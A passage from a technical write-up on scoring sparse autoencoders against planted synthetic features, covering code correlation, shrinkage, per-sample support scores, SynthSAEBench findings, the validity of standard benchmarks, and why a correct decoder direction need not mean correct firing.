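$$r = \frac{(1-p)\,m^2}{(1-p)\,m^2 + s^2}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, $m = 4.5$ and $s = 0.5$, which is close to a typical SynthSAEBench feature, random strengths give a score of about 0.99. Perfect strengths would add only 0.01, so the score depends almost entirely on when the latent fires. If the standard deviation equals the mean, random strengths give about 0.50.

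The score of a perfectly timed latent with random strengths therefore depends on how the experimenter draws the coefficients:

| Synthetic data | Coefficient of an active feature | Code correlation with perfect timing and random strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Mean about 4.5, standard deviation about 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Choi and colleagues | Log-normal, standard deviation about a quarter of the mean | 0.94 |
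| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 10 of 100 features active | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.73 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Standard normal, so negative half the time | 0 |

A ReLU latent that copied every positive coefficient exactly and output zero otherwise would also score about 0.73 on O'Neill and colleagues' data. A score of about 0.73 can therefore reflect random strengths in one paper and the best a sparse ReLU latent could reasonably do in another.

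If the strengths don't vary at all, code correlation becomes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For rare features, the MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall, and so usually close to F1. Crall (2023) proves the square-root limit in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, though ecologists had already noted it under other names.

Code correlation differs more from F1 when some errors are weak, and it can be high even for a latent with many weak false alarms. If the earlier latent's 600 false alarms were only a tenth as strong as its 900 correct firings, its F1 with a cut-off at zero would still be 0.72, but its code correlation would rise from 0.73 to 0.94.

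### Shrinkage

Multiplying all of a latent's activations by the same positive number doesn't change a Pearson correlation, so a latent that fires at the right times but always at 80 percent, or 8 percent, of the right strength still has a code correlation of exactly 1.

An L1 penalty causes errors much like this. Suppose one feature is active with coefficient $c$, and its latent has the right decoder direction, with unit length. The training loss for an activation $f$ is then $(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The loss is lowest at $f = c - \lambda/2$ if that is positive, so an activation that is too small gives a lower loss than the correct one. The penalty subtracts a constant from the activation instead of multiplying it by a constant, but the correlation hardly changes. For the typical SynthSAEBench feature, subtracting 1 from every activation leaves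 the correlation at 0.9995.

Researchers can measure shrinkage in language models too, where they don't know the true coefficients. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$, the number by which one should divide all the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the inputs. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

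$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]},$$

so if every reconstruction is 0.8 times its input, $\gamma$ is 0.8. On activations from a small language model, autoencoders with an L1 penalty had a $\gamma$ below 1, and it fell further as the penalty increased. Gated autoencoders, which separate the decision to fire from the estimate of strength, had a $\gamma$ of about 1. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports values of about 0.98 for chess autoencoders and 0.80 for Othello ones, so the amount of shrinkage varies a lot between models. Since $\gamma$ describes the whole reconstruction, it can't show which latents are too weak.

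Another test holds fixed the decoder and the set of latents that fired on each sample, and adjusts only the activations to minimise reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced this as a check on TopK. The adjustment tended to increase the activations of ReLU autoencoders but not those of TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and measured the changes. The L1 autoencoder's activations rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91 percent of its reconstruction gap, while the TopK autoencoder's mean activation did not change.

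Refitting the strengths of the firing latents helps only if the right latents fired. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this for autoencoders trained on 5,000 planted features, the codes got worse because most of the firing latents were the wrong ones.

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders all reduce shrinkage by changing how training limits the number of active latents. Choi and colleagues keep an L1 penalty to select the latents for each sample, but then refit the strengths without it before every update of the decoder. Their experiment suggests that shrinkage during training can damage the dictionary as well as the code. They trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. Without refitting, 9,767 latents were dead and the dictionary explained 69 percent of the variance. With refitting, none were dead and it explained 92 percent. The version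 without refitting needed twice the penalty to reach a similar L0, which is probably part of the reason it did so badly.

### Measuring strength separately from timing

With planted features, we can remove timing from the comparison by using only the samples on which the feature is active and the latent fires. Call this set $J$. Correlation within $J$ shows whether stronger coefficients go with stronger activations. A regression slope through the origin shows whether the activations have the right overall scale, and a relative error shows how far they are from the coefficients:

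$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_{J} f c}{\sum_{J} c^2}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{J} (f - c)^2}{\sum_{J} c^2}}.$$

The decoder adds $f_j w_j$ to the reconstruction, so doubling the length of $w_j$ and halving the activation $f_j$ changes nothing. If the decoder directions don't have unit length, one should therefore multiply each activation by the length of its direction before scoring magnitudes.

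Here are the scores of four latents with perfect timing, for a feature with $p = 0.01$, $m = 4.5$ and $s = 0.5$:

| Activation when the feature is active | Code correlation | Correlation within $J$ | Slope | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the coefficient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 80 percent of the coefficient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The coefficient minus 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
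| Random, with the same mean and spread | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

The last row shows why it helps to have both the correlation within $J$ and the relative error. The latent's activations have zero correlation with the feature's strength, but they are typically off by only 16 percent because the coefficients vary so little. The latent is therefore usable for a rough estimate of strength, but not for ranking inputs by how strongly they contain the feature.

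A slope below 1 can come from an imperfectly aligned decoder direction as well as from shrinkage. If a latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.87 with the feature, the activation that best reconstructs that feature alone is 0.87 times the coefficient. An encoder trained to minimise reconstruction error should then produce a slope of 0.87.

A slope near 1 can also hide errors that depend on which other features are active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example in which matching pursuit gets the strengths wrong even though the directions and the set of active latents are exactly right. Two features have coefficients 5 and 4, and their directions have a dot product of 0.15. Matching pursuit picks the stronger feature first and assigns it 5 + 4 × 0.15 = 5.6 instead of 5, because it includes the part of the second feature that overlaps with the first. It then assigns the second feature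 3.91 instead of 4.

Overlap causes the same problem for ordinary encoders. On SynthSAEBench data, an encoder row equal to the feature's own direction would pick up interference with a standard deviation of about 0.9, larger than the coefficients' typical spread of 0.5. Even with perfect timing, its correlation within $J$ would be only about 0.5. A low value on these data is therefore unsurprising, and it could not be inferred from the code correlation of about 0.98.

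$J$ excludes samples where the latent misses the feature. If a latent fires only when its feature is strong, these scores describe its behaviour only on strong examples, so they should be reported with firing recall.

### Scoring one sample at a time

In a table of activations with a row for each sample and a column for each latent, the scores so far all compare columns, while support scores compare rows. Support scores matter most to someone who uses the latents that fire on a particular input to tell which features the model is using there.

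For one sample, let $S$ be the set of active planted features and $T$ the set of features whose latents fire. Then

$$\text{support precision} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{support recall} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard overlap} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}.$$

Suppose features 1, 4 and 7 are active, and the latents for features 1, 4, 9 and 12 fire. Two of the four firings are correct, so support precision is 0.50. Latents fired for two of the three active features, so support recall is 0.67. F1 is therefore 0.57. The two sets contain five features altogether and share two, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.40. Jaccard overlap is lower than F1 unless both are 0 or 1. Exact recovery is the share of samples on which $S$ and $T$ are identical, and this sample doesn't count towards it because the sets differ.

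Barin-Pacela and colleagues define support precision and recall this way. They pair latents with features by decoder direction for these scores but by activation for code correlation, so the two kinds of score can use different pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report precision and recall, but they average theirs over latents. For whole samples, they report only L0.

High support recall means little without precision. When 10 of 100 planted features were active, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders that Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained fired about 90 percent of their latents on every sample. Their recall was high, but their precision was about 0.1, the same as firing latents at random.

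When there are fewer latents than features, we need to restrict $S$, for example to the features that have a matching latent, and say that we did. If we counted all the features, even a perfect detector of the 4,096 most common SynthSAEBench features would have a support recall of only about 0.74. It seems best to keep unmatched latents in $T$ and count them as false alarms. Otherwise an autoencoder could fire any number of unmatched latents without lowering its score.

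Support scores also need a rule for very small activations, especially with iterative methods. O'Neill and colleagues trained one such method on activations from the language model GPT-2, with 16,896 latents. None of its activations were exactly zero, so a cut-off at zero counted every latent as firing on every sample. Ignoring values below 0.00001 reduced L0 to about 18.6. Some of their plots sensibly show results for several cut-offs.

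### Exact recovery

Exact recovery is a very strict score. If 34 features are active and the autoencoder detects each one 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it detects all of them on $0.97^{34}$, or about 36 percent, of samples. Even the supervised probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the true labels averaged a recall of only 96.8 percent. To detect all 34 features on 90 percent of samples, the autoencoder would need a recall of 99.7 percent.

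False alarms lower the score further. Suppose each of the roughly 16,350 inactive features has its own latent, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The chance that none of these latents fires is about 19 percent. When misses are also counted, about 7 percent of samples have exactly the right support.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. With the same 97 percent recall and no false alarms, exact recovery could be as high as 97 percent, if the autoencoder missed all 34 features on 3 percent of samples and none on the rest. It could also be zero, if the autoencoder missed exactly one feature on every sample. Average recall is the same in both cases, but they are very different for someone interpreting individual inputs. I would report exact recovery only next to support precision and recall, since a value near zero could come from one error per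 sample or from thirty.

### The right number of firings

It is tempting to check the support by comparing the autoencoder's L0 with the true L0. If each feature has one latent, however, then on any sample

$$|T| - |S| = \text{false alarms} - \text{misses}.$$

Matching the true average L0 shows only that an autoencoder's false alarms and misses are equally common. For example, if ten features are active in every sample, an autoencoder that fires ten wrong latents each time still matches the true L0.

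Autoencoders can fire about the right number of latents and still match the planted features poorly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues planted ten active features per sample, and their TopK autoencoders fired about ten latents. Support precision was 0.49 with 100 planted features and 0.03 with 5,000. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, TopK autoencoders had an L0 of 60, equal to the true average, at every dictionary size. Their code correlation was 0.862 with 3,072 features and 0.023 with 12,288. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also set the target L0 to the true value, 20, and the autoencoders still recovered almost none of the planted directions.

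TopK has a further problem when the number of active features varies, because it fires the same number of latents on every sample. If $k$ is 60, it must miss at least ten features when 70 are active and produce at least ten false alarms when 50 are active. In the data of Choi and colleagues, each of 3,072 features is active independently, with an average of 60 per sample and a standard deviation of about 7.7. Even a TopK autoencoder that ranked every active feature above every inactive one would average about three misses and three false alarms per sample. Its support precision and recall could not exceed about 0.95, and it could recover the full support without false alarms only when exactly 60 features were active, which happens on about 5 percent of samples. BatchTopK, ReLU and JumpReLU don't have this limit, and it doesn't arise in the data of O'Neill and colleagues because the number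 of active features there is fixed.

The true L0 can also be the wrong target. A perfect detector of the 4,096 most common SynthSAEBench features would fire about 25 latents per sample on average. Raising its L0 to the true value of 34 would add about nine false alarms per sample.

### When averages over latents and samples disagree

Averages over samples, like scores pooled over firings, depend mostly on the common features, so they can disagree sharply with averages over latents.

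For example, imagine data with ten common features, each active on 40 percent of samples, and 990 rare ones, each active on 0.1 percent. An average sample then has four active common features and about one active rare feature. Compare two autoencoders with one latent per feature and no false alarms:

| Autoencoder | Recall averaged over latents | Recall averaged over samples |
|---|---|---|
| Detects only the common features | 0.01 | About 0.8 |
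| Detects only the rare features | 0.99 | About 0.2 |

Both averages are valid. The average over samples better indicates how complete a description of a typical input will be. For finding a rare feature, such as one connected with deception, the average over latents is more relevant, and the recall of that feature's latent is more relevant still.

### Which errors each score detects

The table below assumes the pairs are fixed. If the pairs come from decoder directions, a decoder error large enough to change a latent's partner will also lower the other scores.

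| Score | False alarms | Misses | Strengths all too small | Random strengths | Wrong decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction score | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Firing or support precision | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Firing or support recall | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| F1 or Jaccard overlap | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exact recovery | Yes, even one | Yes, even one | No | No | No |
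| L0 compared with true L0 | Only if they outnumber misses | Only if they outnumber false alarms | No | No | No |
| Code correlation | Yes, but weak ones barely count | Yes, but weak ones barely count | No | Barely, if coefficients vary little | No |
| Correlation on jointly active samples | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Regression slope | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative error on jointly active samples | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

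## What studies found when they measured both direction and firing

Few studies have scored both the directions and the firing of latents in the same autoencoders. The most systematic is SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built because benchmarks for language-model autoencoders are too noisy to distinguish similar designs, and because many earlier synthetic experiments had fewer than ten features.

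### How SynthSAEBench works

The activation vectors in the standard data are about as long as those in layer 10 of Pythia-160M. Of the 16,384 planted features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. The other 5,504 are not in any tree.

The rules about parents and siblings would make child features much rarer than intended, so the generator raises the child's probability before applying them. For example, if a child should be active on 1 percent of samples and its parent on 5 percent, the generator switches the child on with a probability of 0.2. The parent rule then removes 19 out of 20 of these activations, leaving the child active on 1 percent of samples. The generator also makes a second, approximate correction for competition between siblings.

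The features also have weak random correlations beyond those from the trees. Each feature gets 25 random loadings with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between two features' underlying Gaussian numbers is the sum of the pairwise products of their loadings. Its typical size is 0.1² × √25 = 0.05, so most of the dependence between features comes from the trees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on these data: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five autoencoders from different random seeds at each setting. The L1 and JumpReLU designs control L0 only indirectly, through a penalty, so a controller adjusted the penalty during training until L0 reached its target. This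 allows all five designs to be compared at the same L0.

### Which designs did best

Matryoshka autoencoders had the best direction scores and the best firing F1, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, which for a single latent means about 27 false alarms and misses combined for every 100 correct firings. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on direction and firing. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came in between and were nearly equal to each other, while the L1 design did poorly on all three measures.

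At low L0, many of Matryoshka's latents almost never fired, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a special training loss to revive them. The loss reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and they think the latents that still rarely fired explain why Matryoshka's scores drop at the lowest L0.

Direction and firing scores rank the designs similarly, but they respond differently to changes in L0. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. Chanin later trained the same five designs at seven values of L0 and plotted both scores. The direction score rose gently with L0 or levelled off. F1 fell steadily from an L0 of 15 upwards in four of the designs, and peaked at around 25 to 30 in Matryoshka. Choosing L0 by direction score would therefore usually lead to a higher value than choosing it by F1, and to latents with more false alarms.

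An L0 of 15 may also be a poor choice. An average sample contains about 25 of the 4,096 most common features, so an autoencoder that tracks those features and fires 15 latents must miss at least ten of them. F1 can still be high because it is averaged over latents and a few very common features may account for most of the misses.

None of these autoencoders had a nearly perfect decoder, and direction scores in Chanin's set were all below 0.8. SynthSAEBench therefore mostly shows imperfect directions and imperfect firing together. Other evidence is needed to show that latents can have good directions but fire badly.

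### The comparison with supervised probes

The supervised probes had an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968, or about 5 errors for every 100 correct detections. They needed fewer than 2 million labelled samples, compared with 200 million unlabelled samples for the autoencoders.

To decide whether a feature is active, a probe and a JumpReLU latent both take the dot product of the activation with a weight vector and check whether the result passes a threshold. A JumpReLU encoder could therefore detect the common features about as well as the probes do, if training found the right weights and thresholds. This makes it hard to blame the autoencoders' F1 on superposition alone, or on the simplicity of a one-pass encoder.

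The size of the gap is less certain, because only the probes had tuned cut-offs and the two averages may cover different features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested probes only on the 4,096 most common features, but some latents may be matched to rarer ones, which would lower those latents' precision. Scoring both methods on the same features, with tuned cut-offs for both, would settle this.

### When firing strengths vary more

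Direction and firing scores diverged most clearly when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how much the coefficients vary. They gave all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, keeping the autoencoders' L0 at 25. At high standard deviations, every design had a better direction score and a worse F1. They suggest that very strong firings make a feature's direction stand out, while very weak ones look like interference. The L1 design, one of the worst on the standard data, had the best direction score at high standard deviations, and they don't know why.

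Their explanation is plausible, but part of the drop in F1 at the top of the range probably comes from how the data are generated. When the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 10, about a third of the drawn coefficients are negative, and the generator replaces these with zero. A parent with a coefficient of zero also switches off its children. The number of active features therefore falls from 34 to below 23, while the autoencoders still fire 25 latents, so some false alarms are unavoidable. If the evaluation code counts features by their original on-off draw, as the paper's definition does, measured recall falls too. At a standard deviation of 2.5, only about 4 percent of the coefficients are negative, so results near that value are a fairer test.

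### Other changes to the data

More superposition lowered both scores for matching pursuit, but increased the share of variance its reconstruction explained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made 16,384 features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. The other designs explained less of the variance as overlap increased. At each step, matching pursuit can use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the remaining error without identifying the active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this is one reason the ordinary one-pass encoder has been so hard to beat.

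Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered F1 and had mixed effects on direction scores. The correlation setting ranged from 0 to 0.25, but the generator shrinks all the loadings whenever any feature's loadings become too large. With 25 loadings for each of 16,384 features, this starts at a setting of about 0.13, where the typical correlation is only 0.08, and higher settings change nothing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about features that often occur together, apart from those in the same tree.

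Changing the number of loadings per feature had almost no effect. The overall pattern also held when all features were rarer, or when the trees had six levels below the root instead of three. Matryoshka was still best on direction and firing, and matching pursuit was still best on reconstruction.

### Is the autoencoder too narrow?

The autoencoders had a quarter as many latents as there were features, which could explain some of their errors. A perfect score is still possible at this width. Chanin built an "oracle" whose 4,096 latents had the exact directions and coefficients of the first 4,096 features, and it scored 1 on both measures by construction. But an average sample also contains about nine features that the oracle has no latents for, and these make up roughly a quarter of the activation's squared length. Training minimises reconstruction error, so it favours latents that mix in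 some of the missing features over latents that match one feature exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this mixing is the problem they want researchers to solve. They argue that a good design should find clean features even when it has too few latents. That is a reasonable defence of the benchmark as a target, but we still can't tell how much of the missing F1 comes from the narrow dictionary and how much from superposition, correlation or training, because all of the published autoencoders have 4,096 latents. Training one with 16,384 latents would help separate these causes.

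*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* offers some indirect evidence, though it scored planted features only by direction. In its main experiment, the autoencoders had as many latents as there were features, 3,200, so a shortage of latents can't explain the features they missed. When every feature was equally common, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. When the frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them the most common features. All four designs still explained about 71 percent of the variance.

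TopK scored almost perfectly on direction, but it must have made firing errors, because it fires exactly 20 latents on every sample while the number of active features varies. Even with a perfect ranking and one latent per feature, its support precision and recall, pooled over samples, could not exceed about 0.91. Both may have been much lower, but nobody measured them.

The same study also trained its four designs on SynthSAEBench data and reported mean max cosine similarity, again without a firing score:

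| Design | Cosine similarity, L0 = 20 | Cosine similarity, L0 = 100 | Variance explained, L0 = 20 | Variance explained, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka comes last here, although it had the best directions in the original benchmark. The dictionaries were probably much wider than in that benchmark, because 4,096 latents could not reach an average of 0.825 if the average covers all 16,384 features. Each latent would have to represent four features, and a direction midway between four nearly perpendicular ones has a cosine of only about 0.5 with each. The training settings and the measure also differed, so it's unclear which change reversed the ranking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK,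 which did best here.

The best directions in this table also come with many false alarms. At an L0 of 100, TopK fires about three times as many latents as there are active features. If each feature has one matching latent, support precision can be at most 34/100, or 0.34. Lowering L0 to 20 would remove most of these false alarms but reduce the cosine similarity to 0.644.

### Do the standard benchmarks track either score?

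Language model researchers rely on indirect tests such as those in SAEBench. In May 2026, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check three of these tests against the true scores. He included his 35 trained autoencoders (seven for each design), three he made deliberately bad (two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder), and the perfect oracle.

He built synthetic versions of the three tests:

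- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a planted feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098".
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains classifiers for four sibling features, switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the other three.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on samples where two features are either both active or both inactive, so that it can't separate them. It then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted feature and measures how much of the bias disappears.

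The table gives each test's rank correlation with the two true scores across the 35 trained autoencoders, for the 4,096 most common features.

| Test | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with firing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | -0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
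| TPP | 10 | -0.03 | -0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | -0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | -0.64 | -0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks directions fairly well, which is surprising because it never uses the decoder. None of the tests tracks F1 well. Chanin counted a test as successful if it tracked either score, and he names finding one that tracks F1 as a goal for future work. For now, a better sparse probing score for a language-model autoencoder gives little reason to think its latents fire more accurately.

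L0 may explain much of this table. Across these autoencoders, direction scores mostly rise with L0 and F1 mostly falls. A test whose scores rise with L0 regardless of quality will therefore tend to correlate positively with direction and negatively with F1, as TPP does with 500 latents. Comparing the five designs at each L0 would show whether the tests measure quality or just L0, but five autoencoders are too few for a precise answer.

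SCR has a more basic fault. With ten latents switched off, the perfect oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. SCR's correlation with direction scores ranged from -0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed the frequency or spread of the planted features, but he trained only five autoencoders per variant, so much of this variation could be chance. He recommends against using SCR or TPP at all.

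SCR and TPP use the decoder, so shuffling it should lower their scores. For Gemma 2 2B, shuffling lowered SCR from 0.208 to about zero, so the damage was visible even on this unreliable test. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004. Chanin counts this as a clear drop too, but it is weaker evidence than the drop in SCR because TPP's standard deviation on the intact autoencoder was 0.029 over three runs. A larger version of sparse probing, with 113 tasks, gave 0.881 both before and after the shuffle.

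### Latents that match a feature but don't fire for it

A small experiment from July 2026 looked for latents that point in the right direction but fail to respond to their feature. The experimenter trained a toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions, then trained L1 and TopK autoencoders on its activations, with three random seeds per setting. For each well-represented feature, the experimenter found the latent with the closest decoder direction, then presented the feature alone.

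In a deliberately weak setting, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature appeared alone. One of them had a cosine similarity of 0.92, above the usual standard of 0.90 for calling a feature recovered. In the best setting, a TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 4, 2 of the 22 never fired. These two cases are harder to dismiss because the autoencoder could activate four latents for the one feature present, and the matched latent was still not among them. Across features, cosine similarity correlated at 0.66 with how specifically removing or amplifying a latent affected the network's output.

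The result supports checking firing separately from direction, but the rates don't generalise. The figure of 17 comes from a setting designed to be poor, and many of its matches may have been much worse than 0.92. Two failures among 22 features would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 to 30 percent. The test also presents one feature at a time, so it may understate recall on ordinary samples, because a latent that doesn't fire for its feature alone might still fire when that feature appears with others. Repeating the test on the training distribution and measuring each latent's firing precision and recall would be easy and more informative.

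### Board games: known states, unknown directions

When a model is trained on a board game, researchers know the board states, so they can score firing on a real network's learned activations. But they have no true direction to compare with a latent's decoder.

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two small models, one for chess and one for Othello. Both models received only lists of moves, not board positions. The catalogue of chess properties included 768 for the positions of pieces (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and others for strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned. The researchers also used the scores to test p-annealing, a new training method that gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of the active latents. Autoencoders trained this way performed about as well as gated autoencoders, which take more computation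 to train.

They acknowledge that the scores depend on which properties researchers think of. A good latent can score poorly if the catalogue omits its property. Suppose a latent fires exactly when a square holds a disc belonging to the player about to move. If the catalogue lists only black and white discs, the latent will match "black" on about half of its firings and miss about half of the black discs, because the players alternate. Its F1 would be about 0.5, even though it detects its own property perfectly. Planted features avoid this problem because the catalogue is complete.

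Later work disagrees about how well board-game scores separate designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the Matryoshka design and tested it on the chess model. It did about as well as ReLU, p-annealed, gated and TopK autoencoders up to an L0 of about 150, and somewhat worse at higher L0. The paper suggests the drop may be because 150 active latents is already a lot for a model with 512 dimensions. Matryoshka's advantage in firing F1 on SynthSAEBench did not appear on the chess model. SynthSAEBench contains many planted trees, which suit a design that learns general features before specific ones, and the positions of individual pieces may have less tree structure.

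In November 2026, Cao and colleagues found much larger differences on Othello. They compared eight designs, each with 8,192 latents and an L0 near 219, and F1 for board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A linear probe trained on the same layer identified the contents of 99.4 percent of squares, so the layer contained almost all the information needed. But the autoencoders differed in more than design. Five came from the 2024 release and were trained on raw activations, while the other three were new and were trained on rescaled ones.

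Even the score of 0.938 doesn't mean that each property has its own accurate latent, because board reconstruction combines latents. The score also doesn't test the decoder directions. Comparing those directions with the weights of the linear probes could be misleading, because a probe's weights are chosen to detect a property in the presence of all the others. When features overlap, these weights can differ from the direction that represents the property, so a low cosine similarity could reflect that difference rather than a fault in the autoencoder.

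## Why a correct decoder direction does not guarantee correct firing

Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for every planted feature and has learned every direction exactly, so its direction score is 1. The most obvious encoder for this decoder uses the same directions again, so that the encoder row of latent $j$ is $d_j$. If we ignore the constant offset, which a bias can remove, the latent's pre-activation is

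$$d_j \cdot x = d_j \cdot \sum_i c_i d_i = c_j + \sum_{i \neq j} c_i \,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The first term is the coefficient the latent should measure. The sum is the interference, to which each active feature adds its coefficient multiplied by its overlap with $d_j$.

### Small examples

Take the three directions in a plane from the earlier example, 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has a dot product of -0.5. Feature 1 is active with a coefficient of 1, feature 2 is active with a coefficient of 0.4, and feature 3 is inactive.

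| Latent | Own coefficient | Interference | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | -0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | -0.5 | -0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | -0.7 | -0.7 |

With ReLU, latent 2 can fail to fire when its feature is active, even though its decoder direction is perfect. When features 1 and 2 are both active, latent 2 fires only if feature 2 is more than half as strong as feature 1. If the two coefficients are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, latent 2 does not fire on a quarter of these samples.

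Lowering the threshold of latent 2 to -0.2 would make the latent fire in this case. But it would then also fire when feature 1 is active alone with a coefficient of 0.1, because its pre-activation would be -0.05.

No encoder row and threshold can make latent 2 fire correctly on every sample. For example, one sample might have coefficients of 1 for feature 1 and 0.4 for feature 2, and another might have 1 for feature 3 and 0.4 for feature 2. The three directions add up to zero, so the average of these two samples is $-0.1\,d_2$. A third sample, with features 1 and 3 both active at 0.1 and feature 2 inactive, is the same point. Because a linear score for the average of two points is the average of their scores, if the first two samples score above the threshold, the third must too, so latent 2 fires incorrectly. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*,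 use collisions like this one to prove when a linear rule must fail.

If at most two features can be active and coefficients cannot be negative, each sample in the plane has only one possible set of coefficients. A method that can do more than compute one weighted sum and apply a threshold can find that set.

Interference can also cause false alarms. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, their dot product is 0.5. When feature 1 is active alone with coefficient $c$, latent 2 has pre-activation $c/2$ and fires unless its threshold is at least that high. But a threshold that high makes latent 2 miss feature 2 whenever feature 2 is active alone with a coefficient below $c/2$.

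Some overlaps do little harm. Shi and colleagues discuss two features that share a single dimension. If one feature has direction +1 and the other -1, then $x = c_1 - c_2$, and two ReLU latents recover both coefficients exactly unless both features are active. If each feature is independently active on 1 percent of samples, with the same distribution of strengths, each latent misses only about 0.5 percent of its feature's appearances. As the features become rarer, the ReLU readout explains nearly all the variance in their coefficients, while any linear readout leaves at least half unexplained. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear readout recovers the coefficients, from non-linear superposition, where it can't.

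### Interference at a realistic size

The same calculation works for simplified data about as large as SynthSAEBench. Suppose the data has 768 dimensions, each sample has about 34 active features with a strength of about 4.5 each, and all the feature directions are random and independent.

The dot product of two random unit vectors in $D$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/D$. An interfering feature with coefficient $c_i$ therefore adds $c_i^2/D$ to the variance, and the standard deviation of the interference is

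$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i \neq j} c_i^2}.$$

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the same variance. With 33 or 34 other features active at a strength of 4.5, the standard deviation is about 0.94. The interference is roughly Gaussian because it is a sum of many small independent terms.

A natural threshold is 2.25, halfway between the strengths of an inactive feature and a typical active one. The latent misses its feature when interference and variation in feature strength together bring the pre-activation below 2.25. If strengths have a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is about 1.06, and recall is about 98 percent. The latent fires falsely when interference alone exceeds 2.25, which happens on about 0.83 percent of the samples where the feature is inactive.

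By the earlier precision formula, these results give a precision of only about 54 percent for a feature active on 1 percent of samples, and about 6 percent for one active on 0.05 percent. Every latent in this calculation has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with its feature. If all 16,384 features had such latents, about 136 latents would fire wrongly on an average sample and about 33 would fire correctly.

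The 98 percent recall depends on strengths varying little. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a separate spread for each feature, and about one in forty exceeds 1.5. With a spread of 1.5, the same threshold would give a recall of about 90 percent.

The calculation also averages over possible sets of directions. In any one dataset the directions are fixed, and some latents get much more interference than others. A latent whose feature overlaps most with a very common feature gets the same interference in many samples, while one with an equally large overlap with a rare feature may get it in only one sample in 2,000.

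### Raising the threshold

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. Under the same assumptions, it has these effects:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision, feature active on 1% of samples | Precision, feature active on 0.05% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 98% | 0.83% | 54% | 6% |
| 3.0 | 92% | 0.07% | 93% | 39% |
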